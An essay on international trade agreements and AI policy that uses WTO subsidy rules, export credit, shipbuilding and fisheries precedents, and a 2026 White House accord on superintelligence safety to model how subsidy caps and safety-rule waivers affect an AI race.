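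Bagwell and Staiger (2006) argued in *Will International Rules on Subsidies Disrupt the World Trading System?* that stricter rules on subsidies could do more harm than good. Before 1995, if a country promised low tariffs and then used a subsidy to take back the market access it had given, its trading partner could complain. The country then had to restore that access, but it could keep the subsidy. The WTO rules that followed let a government challenge almost any subsidy to goods and, in principle, force its removal.

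A government that expects to lose its subsidies may be less willing to cut tariffs. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, governments that can use tariffs, production subsidies and consumption taxes can reach an efficient agreement under the older rules, and the stricter rules prevent some efficient agreements. If production subsidies are their only domestic tool, the stricter rules can help when an efficient agreement relies little on subsidies, but do harm when it relies heavily on them.

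Their model counts harm that crosses borders only when it does so through prices. That is reasonable for most goods, but it leaves out the chance that one country's AI causes a disaster in another. The model therefore gives no reason to tolerate subsidies that increase a shared danger. It does suggest that a cap should leave governments free to pay for things that don't threaten other countries, such as safety research. WTO rules offer a precedent, having protected some subsidies for research and for adapting factories to new environmental rules until the end of 1999.

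### Three earlier agreements on subsidies

Export credits are loans or guarantees that help foreign buyers pay for a country's exports. In 1978 a group of rich countries agreed to limit how generous these could be. Their agreement, which the OECD hosts, sets minimum interest rates, maximum repayment periods and a minimum down payment. It covers services as well as goods, so it could apply to loans for exported AI packages.

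The arrangement is not legally binding, but it has lasted because governments gain little by breaking it. A government that plans to offer better terms than the rules allow has to tell the others, who can match the offer before the buyer signs. WTO rules also encourage compliance by exempting credits that follow the arrangement's interest-rate terms from the ban on export subsidies. The main weakness is that China has not joined. In 2019 Congress told the US Export-Import Bank to compete with Chinese financing in ten fields, including AI.

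In the more ambitious shipbuilding agreement of 1994, the United States, the European Community, Japan, South Korea and others agreed to end most subsidies to shipyards and to penalize yards that sold ships too cheaply. All of them had to ratify it before it could take effect. Large American yards opposed it, and Congress did not approve it in a form the others could accept, so it never came into force. Later talks, which China joined for a time, also failed. A single company's lobbying could block an AI agreement in the same way, particularly if the company is a national champion.

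Governments had more success limiting fishing subsidies. After about 20 years of talks, WTO members agreed in 2022 to stop subsidizing illegal fishing, fishing of overfished stocks and fishing in unregulated parts of the high seas. The agreement took effect in September 2025, once two-thirds of the members had accepted it. Members reached the deal partly by postponing the hardest question, how to limit the subsidies that build oversized fleets. If members do not agree on broader rules within four years of that date, the agreement will end unless they decide to keep it.

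The fisheries agreement could be a useful model for AI because it bans support for particular harmful activities instead of capping the total. Governments could agree not to support any developer that releases a model without outside tests for dangerous abilities. They would not have to decide whether a power line counts as a subsidy, but they would have to agree on the tests. If there is no way to check compliance, a single dispute could endanger the agreement, as happened to the aircraft truce when the parties argued over the terms of one loan.

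### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is an attempt at common safety standards for leading American companies, but no other government or foreign company signed it.

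According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

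The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

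In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race even if it became law, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. If audits led every lab to double safety's share of compute from 5% to 10%, labs would then increase capability research from 50% to 59% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% at the old speed, but labs would speed up in response and bring it back up to 66%.

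The accord could have a larger effect than these estimates, because the model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a serious problem and persuades the board to delay a release. The effect would be smaller if companies chose lenient auditors or ignored the results.

Gan notes that regular meetings to set standards may already raise antitrust concerns, although the accord covers safety controls and not speed. Companies that agreed among themselves to delay their products would face a greater antitrust risk. Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting limits on speed themselves.

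### Moves toward a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the heads of several rival American companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Governments would need these tools before agreeing on speed, because they would first need a way to check compliance.

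Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The export example supports this concern, because both exporting countries would gain from a joint limit on sales. A limit on training more capable models would carry less of this risk than a limit on serving customers.

Past agreements between governments have been much narrower. In November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China recognized in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining which risks would be severe, but China did not join them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limits how fast a company may develop AI.

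### Would a subsidy cap lead to weaker safety rules?

Governments that agreed to cap subsidies could still help their champions by waiving safety rules. The WTO would not usually count such a waiver as a subsidy, because the government pays nothing and gives up no revenue it was owed. The table uses the earlier examples to compare an agreement on subsidies with one on safety. It shows what each country earns, after subtracting its share of the harm, when both governments do whatever is best for their own country within the rules.

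| | Subsidies allowed | Subsidies banned |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers allowed | 2 | 9 |
| Waivers banned | 11.52 | 16 |

When subsidies and waivers are both allowed, each government waives the rule and pays a subsidy of 3 per unit. Each country earns 18, but its share of the harm is 16, which leaves a net gain of 2. Banning only subsidies raises the net gain to 9, and banning only waivers raises it to 11.52.

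In this example, the cap on subsidies does not cause the waivers, since both governments waive the rule with or without the cap. If the other government keeps the rule, the cap even reduces a government's gain from waiving it, from 15.76 to 12. The two kinds of support reinforce each other because waiving the rule lowers the company's costs, which makes a larger subsidy worthwhile.

Governments may not do this if they care more about their champion's market share than about national income. A waiver that saves the champion 3 per unit produces the same sales as a subsidy of 3, so a government that the cap stops from paying the subsidy might waive the safety rule instead. If both governments had been subsidizing but enforcing their safety rules, this switch would leave each country with 9 instead of 11.52, so the cap would make both worse off than the subsidy war did. Nobody has measured how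 often governments make this switch, but it is a serious risk for AI because waiving a rule costs the government little money and is hard to see.

Combining the two limits in one agreement would reduce the risk. A government could then cheat by both waiving the safety rule and subsidizing, and would earn 32.5 for one period. But the other government would stop observing both limits, and the cheater would earn only 2 in every later period. The agreement would last if w were at least 16.5 ÷ 30.5, or 0.54. If the cap on subsidies stayed in place whatever happened, the safety rule would last only if w were at least 0.63.
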